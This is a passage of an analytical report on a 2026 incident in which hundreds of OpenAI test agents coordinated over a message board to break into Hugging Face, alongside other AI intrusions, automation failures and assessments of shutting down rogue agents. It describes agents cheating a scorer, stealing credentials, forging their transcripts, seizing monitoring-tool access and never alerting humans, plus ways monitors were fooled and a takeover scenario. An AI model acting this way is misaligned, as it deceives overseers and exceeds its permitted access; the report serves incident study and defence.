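On their second visit, the investigators checked how complete their transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced roughly a quarter. Most of the evidence about the attack was therefore missing from the transcripts the investigators had.

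For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had accessed the board and gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and the likely author of nearly all the rest. They estimate that the transcripts they had by then covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. They saw only one transcript from before the July restart.

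The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators had at first thought that a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a large project. It was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to other agents. They also learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day inquiry, which would have missed this.

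Their check worked because they could compare two records, the board and the transcripts. It could reveal missing transcripts but not missing messages, because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board.

### AI models as detectives

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average transcript was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read it. Reading all 1,300 would take about 195,000 hours, or nearly a hundred years of full-time work. The investigators instead used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free.

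The AI agents doing this work wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could properly check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

The choice of model made matters worse. The analysis relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attacking agents, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that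 the analysis might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* stresses the investigators' admission that they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have. Some findings are more exposed to this than others. A simple text search can confirm that an agent used the message board. A model inclined to excuse other agents is more likely to affect the finding that they rarely tried to deceive people. It is harder to see why such a model would invent the finding that they wanted to fool their scorer.

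### Transcripts that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries about which command an agent had run or what result came back. The agents were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts. All the false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

The 7% is a minimum. The search missed some cases that the investigators knew about, and a fully successful forgery might leave no trace in the transcript. The investigators argue that agents capable of forging without a trace would probably also have left some half-successful attempts, and they found none. This argument is reasonable, but the agents improved quickly, going from adding text to a command's result to replacing the whole command in less than two days.

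The agents left their written reasoning alone, which helped the investigators. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, but a search for agents planning to falsify their reasoning found none. The reasoning could therefore reveal a forgery. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra describes seeing agents think that they were about to fake a command, followed by a command and a result that didn't match.

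False entries therefore damage the account of what the agents did more than the account of why they did it. Hugging Face's own logs also provide a second record of what the agents did there. The engineer in the invented case should likewise compare the agent's transcript with the log of the server it entered, if the agent could not have changed that log.

It is unclear why the agents ignored their reasoning, since a scorer with the full transcript could also have read it. The investigators suggest that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on models' reasoning may have taught the agents that nobody would grade it. Later models may not make the same assumption.

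Agents could also have altered the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of machines that ran it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and they think it unlikely that the board had changed much before it was copied. A smaller problem is that the transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks, half the estimates were within 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

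### Why the agents joined the attack

A harmful action doesn't prove a harmful motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that researchers investigating alarming behaviour by AI models have mostly found benign explanations. In Google DeepMind's work on shutdown resistance, for example, clearer instructions made the resistance disappear. Confusion about the instructions cannot explain the Hugging Face attack in the same way. The agents were told to use one particular weakness in the target software and that other approaches would fail. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that they were doing something else.

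The test gave the agents a reason to cheat. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. Tens of thousands of agents started work, and about 1,200, most with impossible tasks, found the message board. Within four hours they had confirmed a method for producing the correct answer to any task, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. But they wrongly expected the scorer to check their methods, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate.

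The investigators had AI analysts examine the reasoning of 100 of the roughly 700 attacking agents, all of which had joined during the busiest hour. Most of these 100 agents had several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
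| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' records were the main reason for about 30. These figures are uncertain because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications, and because an agent might have wanted another agent's record either for its solution or for what it revealed about the scorer. If 15 of the 60 really wanted solutions, the two motives would be equally common. The evidence that the agents wanted to cheat is much stronger than the evidence about what they most hoped to find.

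Many agents had no clear plan and joined the attack because others had joined. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Someone who had studied the same model working alone might not have predicted this group behavior.

Some agents gathered information for the others through experiments that could end their own runs. Many of these apparently self-sacrificing agents believed that they had already seen a forbidden answer and would fail anyway. One still had a very large budget left but reasoned that sacrifice was rational because its own chance of success was near zero. The agent that first proposed a series of these experiments withdrew when its turn came, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Helping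 the group may have been a real motive for these agents, but it was strongest when they had little to lose.

Ethical objections rarely stopped the agents. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The same agent had found the first working Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract data from the company's servers. A profiler who knew about its part in the break-in would probably not have predicted that it would object to the email.

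None of the agents warned a human. The investigators found between three and six that considered it, but these agents said that reporting was not their task or that they saw no way to do it. A clearly marked reporting channel might have helped in those few cases, but it would have made little difference to the hundreds of agents that never considered reporting the attack.

### Guessing the motive from outside

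Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion itself, without access to the agents' reasoning. Commercial models refused the material, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyze its log. Within hours, it had identified which credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from what looked like decoys. Using an open-weight model also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house.

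OpenAI's cybersecurity filters also hindered its guests' analysis until the company let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready before an attack. Its choice of GLM-5.2 had another advantage, which it could not have known about because it had not yet identified the attackers. The model comes from a different developer than the attackers, so there was less reason to fear that it would be biased in their favour.

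In its first disclosure, on 16 July, the company in effect profiled an unknown offender. It correctly described the intruder as an autonomous system, apparently built on software for security research. It suggested that the underlying model was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had broken or an open-weight one without restrictions, but did not mention that a developer might have been testing its own models. The company may also have mistaken some failed attempts for decoys, since most of the agents' actions failed and the later inquiry found little sign of agents trying to mislead people.

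The disclosure did not suggest a motive. In its later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. By then, Hugging Face could draw on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had said on 21 July that its models were after the answers, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, and Fortune reports that OpenAI contributed to the timeline.

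Even with that help, the conclusion was only partly right. The agents were trying to cheat, and 89 of the 100 sampled showed an interest in solutions or other agents' records. But most of them were mainly trying to learn how to get their cheating past the scorer.

This mistake would have mattered little to a defender deciding what to guard. Either motive would have led the agents to private data about the test, so an alarm there would have been useful. The mistake would have mattered more to someone predicting when the agents would stop. An agent that wants the answers should stop after finding them, but these agents could already produce the answers before they reached Hugging Face. Telling them that nobody would check their methods might have weakened their motive more than giving them every solution.

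### What ended most of the attack?

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not explain why. The agents that stopped included all 11 that the AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Hugging Face did not cut off the remaining agents until the following day.

Greenblatt and his colleagues think an outside process probably killed the runs, because they had not seen the agents discuss running out of budget at that point. They don't know what the process was or whether anyone intended it. Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards, partly because the coordinators had gone and partly because the agents had found little about the scorer.

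If the halt was an accident, luck slowed the attack more than either company's defences did. Hugging Face still took an essential step by shutting out the remaining agents, but the attack was much smaller by then. The case is therefore weak evidence that a defender can stop hundreds of agents at full strength.

### Who should investigate?

In July, before the first visit, METR had described the inquiry it wanted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR called on AI companies to keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. METR had already collected 44 incidents through its work on the *Frontier Risk Report*, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover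 up misbehaviour.

The proposed investigations would cover what drove the agents, which parts of their training had encouraged it, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause. The table compares the access METR wanted with what the three investigators got.

| METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
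|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but the main model was not |
| See complete transcripts or the original environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Origins in training were out of scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data to see what changes | Origins in training were out of scope |
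| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had allowed for narrower inquiries that could establish basic facts quickly, and this one did so. It showed the goals most of the agents reported, but finding out why a model would attack another company for a test score requires experiments on the model and its training.

Critics have argued that an inquiry on these terms should not be called independent. OpenAI set the dates, provided the evidence and the computing resources, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. The report's private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one.

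METR addresses some of this in the report. It took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the removals disclosed in the report. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

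That admission supports part of the critics' case. Still, the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, and the company shared raw reasoning it could have withheld. The limits on the investigation's scope probably did more harm than the redactions. The investigators had agreed not to examine the decisions OpenAI's staff made in May and June, so the company had nothing about them to redact.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation and healthcare have formal reporting systems that cover near-misses as well as accidents. A similar system for AI agents might have recorded OpenAI's message board in May, before it led to an attack. Some critics want an AI equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes without needing an airline's invitation. Investigators with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about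 whether a company would invite them back.

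## Other cases of machines outrunning people: AI intrusions, trading failures and computer worms

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may be a poor guide to how agents usually exceed their limits, because hundreds of agents carried it out together and most agents work alone. Bouke looked for a pattern in 22 incidents reported between January 2025 and September 2026. In each one, an agent did or tried to do something its operator had not allowed, and the developer, an evaluator or a public authority had published a first-hand account.

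### What 22 incidents have in common

In 13 of the incidents, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help. Five of the accounts don't mention stopping. The agent's out-of-bounds action succeeded in 20 cases, and the other two were experiments set up so that nothing could leave the sandbox. In 19 cases, an environment that should have been isolated could reach the internet. OpenAI's package store was an example of this very common mistake.

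The message board was also less unusual than it first seemed. In all seven incidents that involved several agents, the agents improvised a shared channel that nobody had meant to give them, such as a disused public wiki or a file-hosting site. The July incident stood out for its scale, since no other incident involved anything like 1,200 agents, and 14 of the 22 involved only one.

Six of the incidents began with a task that the agent could not complete within its limits. Many of the tasks in OpenAI's hacking test were also like this. In three other incidents, the agent could have completed the task within its limits but broke them anyway. Nine accounts don't make clear whether the task was possible within the limits. Removing every impossible task would probably prevent some incidents but not others.

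A few agents did stop. Google's Gemini broke into outside systems three times during one company's tests, and each time it stopped after identifying the target as real. An Anthropic research model also stopped its attack after identifying the machine it had entered as unrelated to its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had identified the attack as out of bounds but mostly continued, so identifying a boundary does not reliably stop an agent from crossing it.

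The 20 successes in 22 incidents don't show how often agents get past barriers, because an agent that tries and gives up rarely becomes the subject of an incident report. The sample is also heavily weighted towards AI developers and their evaluators, who look for such behaviour and sometimes publish it. Only one of the 22 incidents happened in ordinary commercial use, when an agent deleted a company's production database. A second reader of the same accounts agreed with Bouke in 77% of cases on whether the agent stopped, and in only 55% on whether the task was possible.

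Most accounts of incidents in evaluations omit the date on which anyone noticed, which is what a defender would most like to know. In one account that includes it, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August. Any plausible improvement in how quickly staff respond to alerts would have done little to shorten that delay.

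### When people send the agents

In those incidents, nobody had wanted the agent to break in. Spies and criminals also use agents to break in deliberately, and defenders must then keep up with an agent that a person is directing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

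Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, making several requests a second at its peak. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours to find and prepare a way in, and a person then reviewed its findings for two to ten minutes. In another, it spent two to six hours stealing and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to keep. If the shortest reviews followed the shortest AI runs and the longest followed the longest, each hour of the AI's work needed between two and three and a half minutes of human attention, so one person could have kept about 20 such operations going at once.

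The attackers had to check all of Claude's results, because it often overstated them and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was writing about the models of 2025, and the December 2026 tests described below suggest that the obstacle has shrunk.

Speed also helped to expose the attackers. They had divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and had told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. A person reading any single request might have found nothing wrong with it. But the commands came several a second, faster than a person could type them, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

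Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 but does not say when it began, so we can't tell how long detection took. During its ten-day investigation, the company banned accounts as it found them. The bans cut the attackers off from Claude but did not close any back doors in victims' systems. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to those systems to other teams, which may never have used Claude.

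*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes a smaller case, an attack that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the published times span 69 minutes.

| Time (UTC) | What the intruder did | Time left before the last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Connected to the first machine | 69 minutes |
| 18:24:14 | Began looking for passwords and keys | 68 minutes |
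| 19:26:31 | First used a stolen key on a cloud account | 6 minutes |
| 19:30:30 | Logged in to a second machine | 2 minutes |
| 19:32:23 | Made the last recorded copy from an internal database | 0 |

Most of the 69 minutes passed between the theft of the keys and their first use. Clark thinks the attacker was moving the keys from one set of tools to another. Once the agent had access to the second machine, it took 113 seconds to explore it and copy the database. An engineer who takes 45 minutes to react could have stopped the agent before it copied the database if the first connection had woken her. If her only alarm had been on the cloud account, she would have been about 39 minutes too late.

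Clark inferred from the way the commands were written that an AI agent ran the later stages. The commands were improvised for a database that the attacker seems to have known nothing about, and one included a note in Chinese about what to try next. This is good evidence, though less direct than a transcript of the agent's work would be. Sysdig also sells software that detects this kind of attack, and Clark doesn't say who owned the system or mention anyone trying to defend it.

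### How much time defenders usually have

Security companies measure how quickly intruders act in thousands of intrusions, most of them by people. CrowdStrike (2026) tracks breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. In 2025 the average breakout time for criminal groups was 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds. The company describes the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

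The agent in the Sysdig case was slow by this measure. It took 67 minutes to reach a second machine, more than twice the 29-minute average for criminals in 2025. That average probably describes people with good tools better than it does agents. Until August 2026, CrowdStrike's annual threat-hunting reports counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

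Ordinary automation can also remove a delay almost entirely. Criminals often specialise, with one group breaking in and handing the access to another. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A simple script can hand over access that quickly without an agent to make decisions.

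Defenders have not kept pace. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the global median dwell time, the time from an intrusion to its discovery, at 14 days for 2025, up from 11. Mandiant, which is part of Google, investigates breaches for companies, and the figure comes from more than 500,000 hours of that work. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to intruders who stay hidden for a long time on equipment that most companies don't monitor, such as devices at the edge of a network.

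Fourteen days is almost 700 times as long as 29 minutes. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a median and the other an average, and Mandiant and CrowdStrike have different clients. Both companies also sell protection against the dangers they measure. But the gap is so large that these problems hardly matter. Even if criminals had taken ten times as long to spread, they would have needed less than five hours, and the typical victim would still have taken about two weeks to find out. Greater speed will therefore make little difference to most organisations until they can detect even slow attackers.

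### A hardened network with nobody on guard

These cases all involve networks with some weakness that an intruder could find. To test agents against a well-protected network, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building one called Zero Energy. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate sections for office work, administration and research, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had taken over the much harder Zero Energy network in every run they completed, without human help.

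GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range, though with so few runs its true success rate could be as low as about 78%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The slightly earlier GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and that AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to succeed.

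The test favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI was there to respond to alerts. Some of Windows' built-in defences were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". The network was also small, but it lacked the real users and forgotten old equipment that most companies have, which would probably have given the models more to exploit.

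The result therefore measures protection time, meaning how long a good network holds out against a capable agent when nobody is defending it. That time is long enough for human defenders to make a difference. OpenAI's staff took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping their own agents on 19 July. If an alert arrived at the start, a team that slow would have almost ten hours to spare against the median run but would be 16 minutes too late against the fastest. The margin is also shrinking, since the median time fell by nearly two thirds from one Astra model to the next.

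A security team would not necessarily receive that alert. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, warned that the test does not prove a model could evade a capable team. According to Help Net Security, he also thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own. He expects openly available models to match them during 2027, and anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, as AISI did. His colleague Ollie Whitehouse had already argued, in an NCSC statement on the summer's incidents, that detecting an incident after it happened would not be enough.

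### The Slammer worm

Nobody knows yet how fast an AI agent could spread. The Slammer worm, a small program that copied itself between computers in January 2003, spread at close to the upper limit for software that makes no decisions. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), it began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. It infected at least 75,000 machines in all.

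At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in 16 doublings, or under two and a half minutes. Slammer took longer only because its own traffic clogged the networks. People noticed the trouble almost at once, since parts of the internet stopped working and many of Bank of America's cash machines failed, but they took longer to understand it. A warning that named the worm's target and told administrators which kind of traffic to block appeared on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security specialists, at about 07:11 UTC. Slammer had infected almost every machine it could an hour and a half before that.

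Slammer was easy to stop once people knew how. All of its traffic went to one port, which few companies needed to leave open to the internet, so network operators could block it without much disruption. The traffic fell over the following hours. Restarting a machine removed the worm, and an update that Microsoft had published six months earlier prevented reinfection.

Doubling time determines whether a faster response helps. Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes. It would have a little more than doubled in the 45 minutes that the engineer in the invented case takes to react, and a team that responded in 20 minutes would have prevented real damage. Against Slammer, cutting the response from 45 minutes to ten would have saved hardly anyone, and only the update or a block already in place could have protected people.

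The agents in the Hugging Face case were far slower than this, and they had to work out each step. But they did resemble a worm in how they shared passwords: when one agent posted a working password on the message board, every other agent could use it at once. An agent that also started copies of itself on the machines it entered would have a doubling time, and a defender would want to know whether that time was closer to eight seconds or to a day.

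### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American trading company, lost control of its software on the morning of 1 August 2012. The details come from a 2013 order against the company by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held old code, which the new trading orders activated. The old code kept sending orders to the market without accounting for earlier ones that had gone through.

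Trading opened at 9:30. In about 45 minutes, Knight's trading system made four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The company survived only because investors put in $400 million within days, and a competitor soon took it over.

Before the market opened, starting at about 8:01, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and people didn't usually read them. Once trading began, the staff could hardly miss the problem, and nothing in the software was designed to hide it. They were at work and in full control of the machines, but they still needed most of an hour to find the cause.

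Knight's staff also made things worse by acting quickly on a wrong diagnosis. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too. Stopping all trading would have been crude, but it would have worked even if nobody knew what had gone wrong. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. By the end, the unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they had built up evenly, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

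Knight's losses grew steadily while Slammer's infections multiplied, so the same delay had different effects in the two cases. The table is based on the assumptions that Slammer started from one machine and that Knight lost money at a constant rate.

| Time until somebody stops it | Machines infected by Slammer | Knight's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 130 | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | More than 67,000 | $100 million |
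| 45 minutes | Nearly all of at least 75,000 | $460 million |

A faster human response would have helped Knight at any point that morning. The same is true of an agent that works through a list of files or accounts, because stopping it late still saves whatever it hasn't reached, but an agent that gains more access with every step is more like Slammer.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The best example of a machine stopping other machines comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which the two US market regulators described that September in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large investor started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of American shares. The program adjusted its pace to trading volume, regardless of price. Fast automated traders passed the contracts back and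 forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

From 2:41 the price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in the contracts for five seconds, because the waiting orders could have pushed the price down further. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

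A person could not have made that decision in time. The price was falling by 1.7% every 15 seconds, so it would have dropped almost 7% more while somebody took a minute to understand the situation. The halt worked without anybody needing to understand the crash, years before people agreed on its cause. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader whose fake orders, they argued, had contributed to the crash.

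The five-second pause interrupted a loop in which each sale prompted another, and it gave buyers a chance to return. The selling program itself continued until about 2:51, while the price was rising. Recovery after a single pause doesn't prove that the pause caused it, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise.

Other automatic pauses that afternoon did harm. Many trading firms had set their own systems to withdraw when prices moved too sharply, and when they all withdrew at about the same time, some shares had almost no buyers left. Shares in some well-known companies fell to a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Unlike a halt that covers the whole market, one firm's pause leaves the others to carry on without it. Similarly, if a company's AI agents depend on one another and a monitor stops the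 agent that checks the rest, the others could carry on unchecked.

### Why halts suit markets better than agents

An exchange has several advantages over the engineer in the invented case. Its trigger is a price, which everybody can see and nobody has to interpret. Every trade in the contract passes through the exchange's own computers, so a halt stops all trading in it at once. The exchange also settled who had the authority to halt trading long beforehand, by writing the halt into its rules. The on-call staff at OpenAI had none of these advantages on 27 June, when they had to decide whether a strange pattern in a hacking test was serious enough to stop the test.

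A false alarm also does the exchange almost no harm, because it stops trading for only five seconds. The exchange can therefore set the trigger to go off at a mild suspicion. A developer could set the trigger nearly as low only if a paused run can resume where it stopped. Otherwise, each false alarm may waste a weekend's work.

An equivalent of the price is harder to find for an AI agent. Some quantities come close, such as the money an agent spends, the data it sends out of the company or the number of times a system refuses it. A limit on any of these would work without anyone diagnosing the problem first, and a similar limit would have saved Knight. OpenAI could have halted its tests automatically when an agent first reached the internet, since none was supposed to. But such limits only catch harm that affects the quantity being measured. In the invented case, the agent logs in once with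 a valid password, which doesn't affect any total that people would think to monitor.

An agent may also adapt its behaviour to get round the limit, which a falling market can't do with a trading halt. For example, an agent that knows it may send out only a certain amount of data per hour can send slightly less. It could also try to switch off the mechanism. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool, though there is no report that they used them to switch anything off.

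Stock markets have a mild version of this problem, because traders know the rules for halting trading. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when a leading share index fell by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7%. On 7 January the index hit the first limit soon after opening. When trading resumed, the index hit the second limit within a minute or two, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. Many observers concluded that investors had rushed to sell while they still could. The regulator suspended the rule after four days of trading. An AI agent that expects a halt might also rush, doing in its last minutes what it would otherwise have spread over a day.

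Lastly, an exchange can undo some of the damage. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and the investors who had sold shares for a cent got them back. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords but could not undo the copying of its source code.

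## Plans, exercises and expert assessments of shutdown

Hugging Face could not undo the copying of its source code, so it needed to stop the agents before they copied it. Since 2025, companies, evaluators and policy researchers have tried to work out in advance whether and how people could stop such agents. Nobody has yet had to shut down AI agents that were seriously trying to stay running, so the evidence consists of expert judgements, simulated attacks and role-playing exercises. This evidence is weaker than the record of real incidents, but it covers dangers that have not happened yet.

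### Could agents hide inside an AI company?

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed whether the agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could start and sustain a rogue deployment, one that runs without the company's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small one. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

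The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, skills they would need to stay hidden. The most advanced models also relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor reading it would probably discover their plans. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to get through hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

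METR also tested the defences directly by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for three weeks, playing a misbehaving model. The researcher managed to disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors could not read the researcher's notes, and would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had. METR therefore judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same. This protection lasts only as long as models need to write down their plans for such an attack.

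METR's reassuring conclusion also depends on the company starting an investigation and treating the shutdown as urgent. OpenAI's experience fits this. In June, its on-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. When staff recognised an emergency on 19 July, they contained the agents by the next day.

The four companies had no right to approve METR's public report, though they could withhold their own confidential information. Any participant could leave without METR announcing it, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and withdrew. METR expected its conclusion to go out of date quickly because it predicted that agents' ability to keep a rogue deployment going would increase substantially within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

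### Two reassessments after July

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, came away much more worried. Writing for herself and not for METR, she compared the case with typical AI cheating from six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or found the answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents had worked together on projects that outlasted individual runs. She felt this was more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She thought frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

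In Cotra's account of how such a deployment might grow, the agents would first weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company trained more capable models, the agents would try to recruit them into the group, and the new models would be better at hiding it. If the company also handed more of its work to AI, the group could come to control how later models were built. The group would become harder to shut down at each stage, because the people trying to stop it would depend on systems that the agents had already compromised.

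"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. The six-month forecast is more useful because evaluators can check it, though it covers only what agents will be able to do, not whether they will try to do it. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra doesn't find this very comforting, because the agents faked parts of their own transcripts and might easily have used the same methods against human investigators. Still, the case was a poor test of how well people can find agents that are hiding from them.

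Anthropic reached a calmer conclusion about its own models, although it raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

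METR then reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

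The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Both of METR's assessments found the danger limited, largely because the models were not yet good enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason gets weaker as models improve, whereas a tested ability to shut agents down would not depend on the agents being incompetent.

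### Pausing within half an hour

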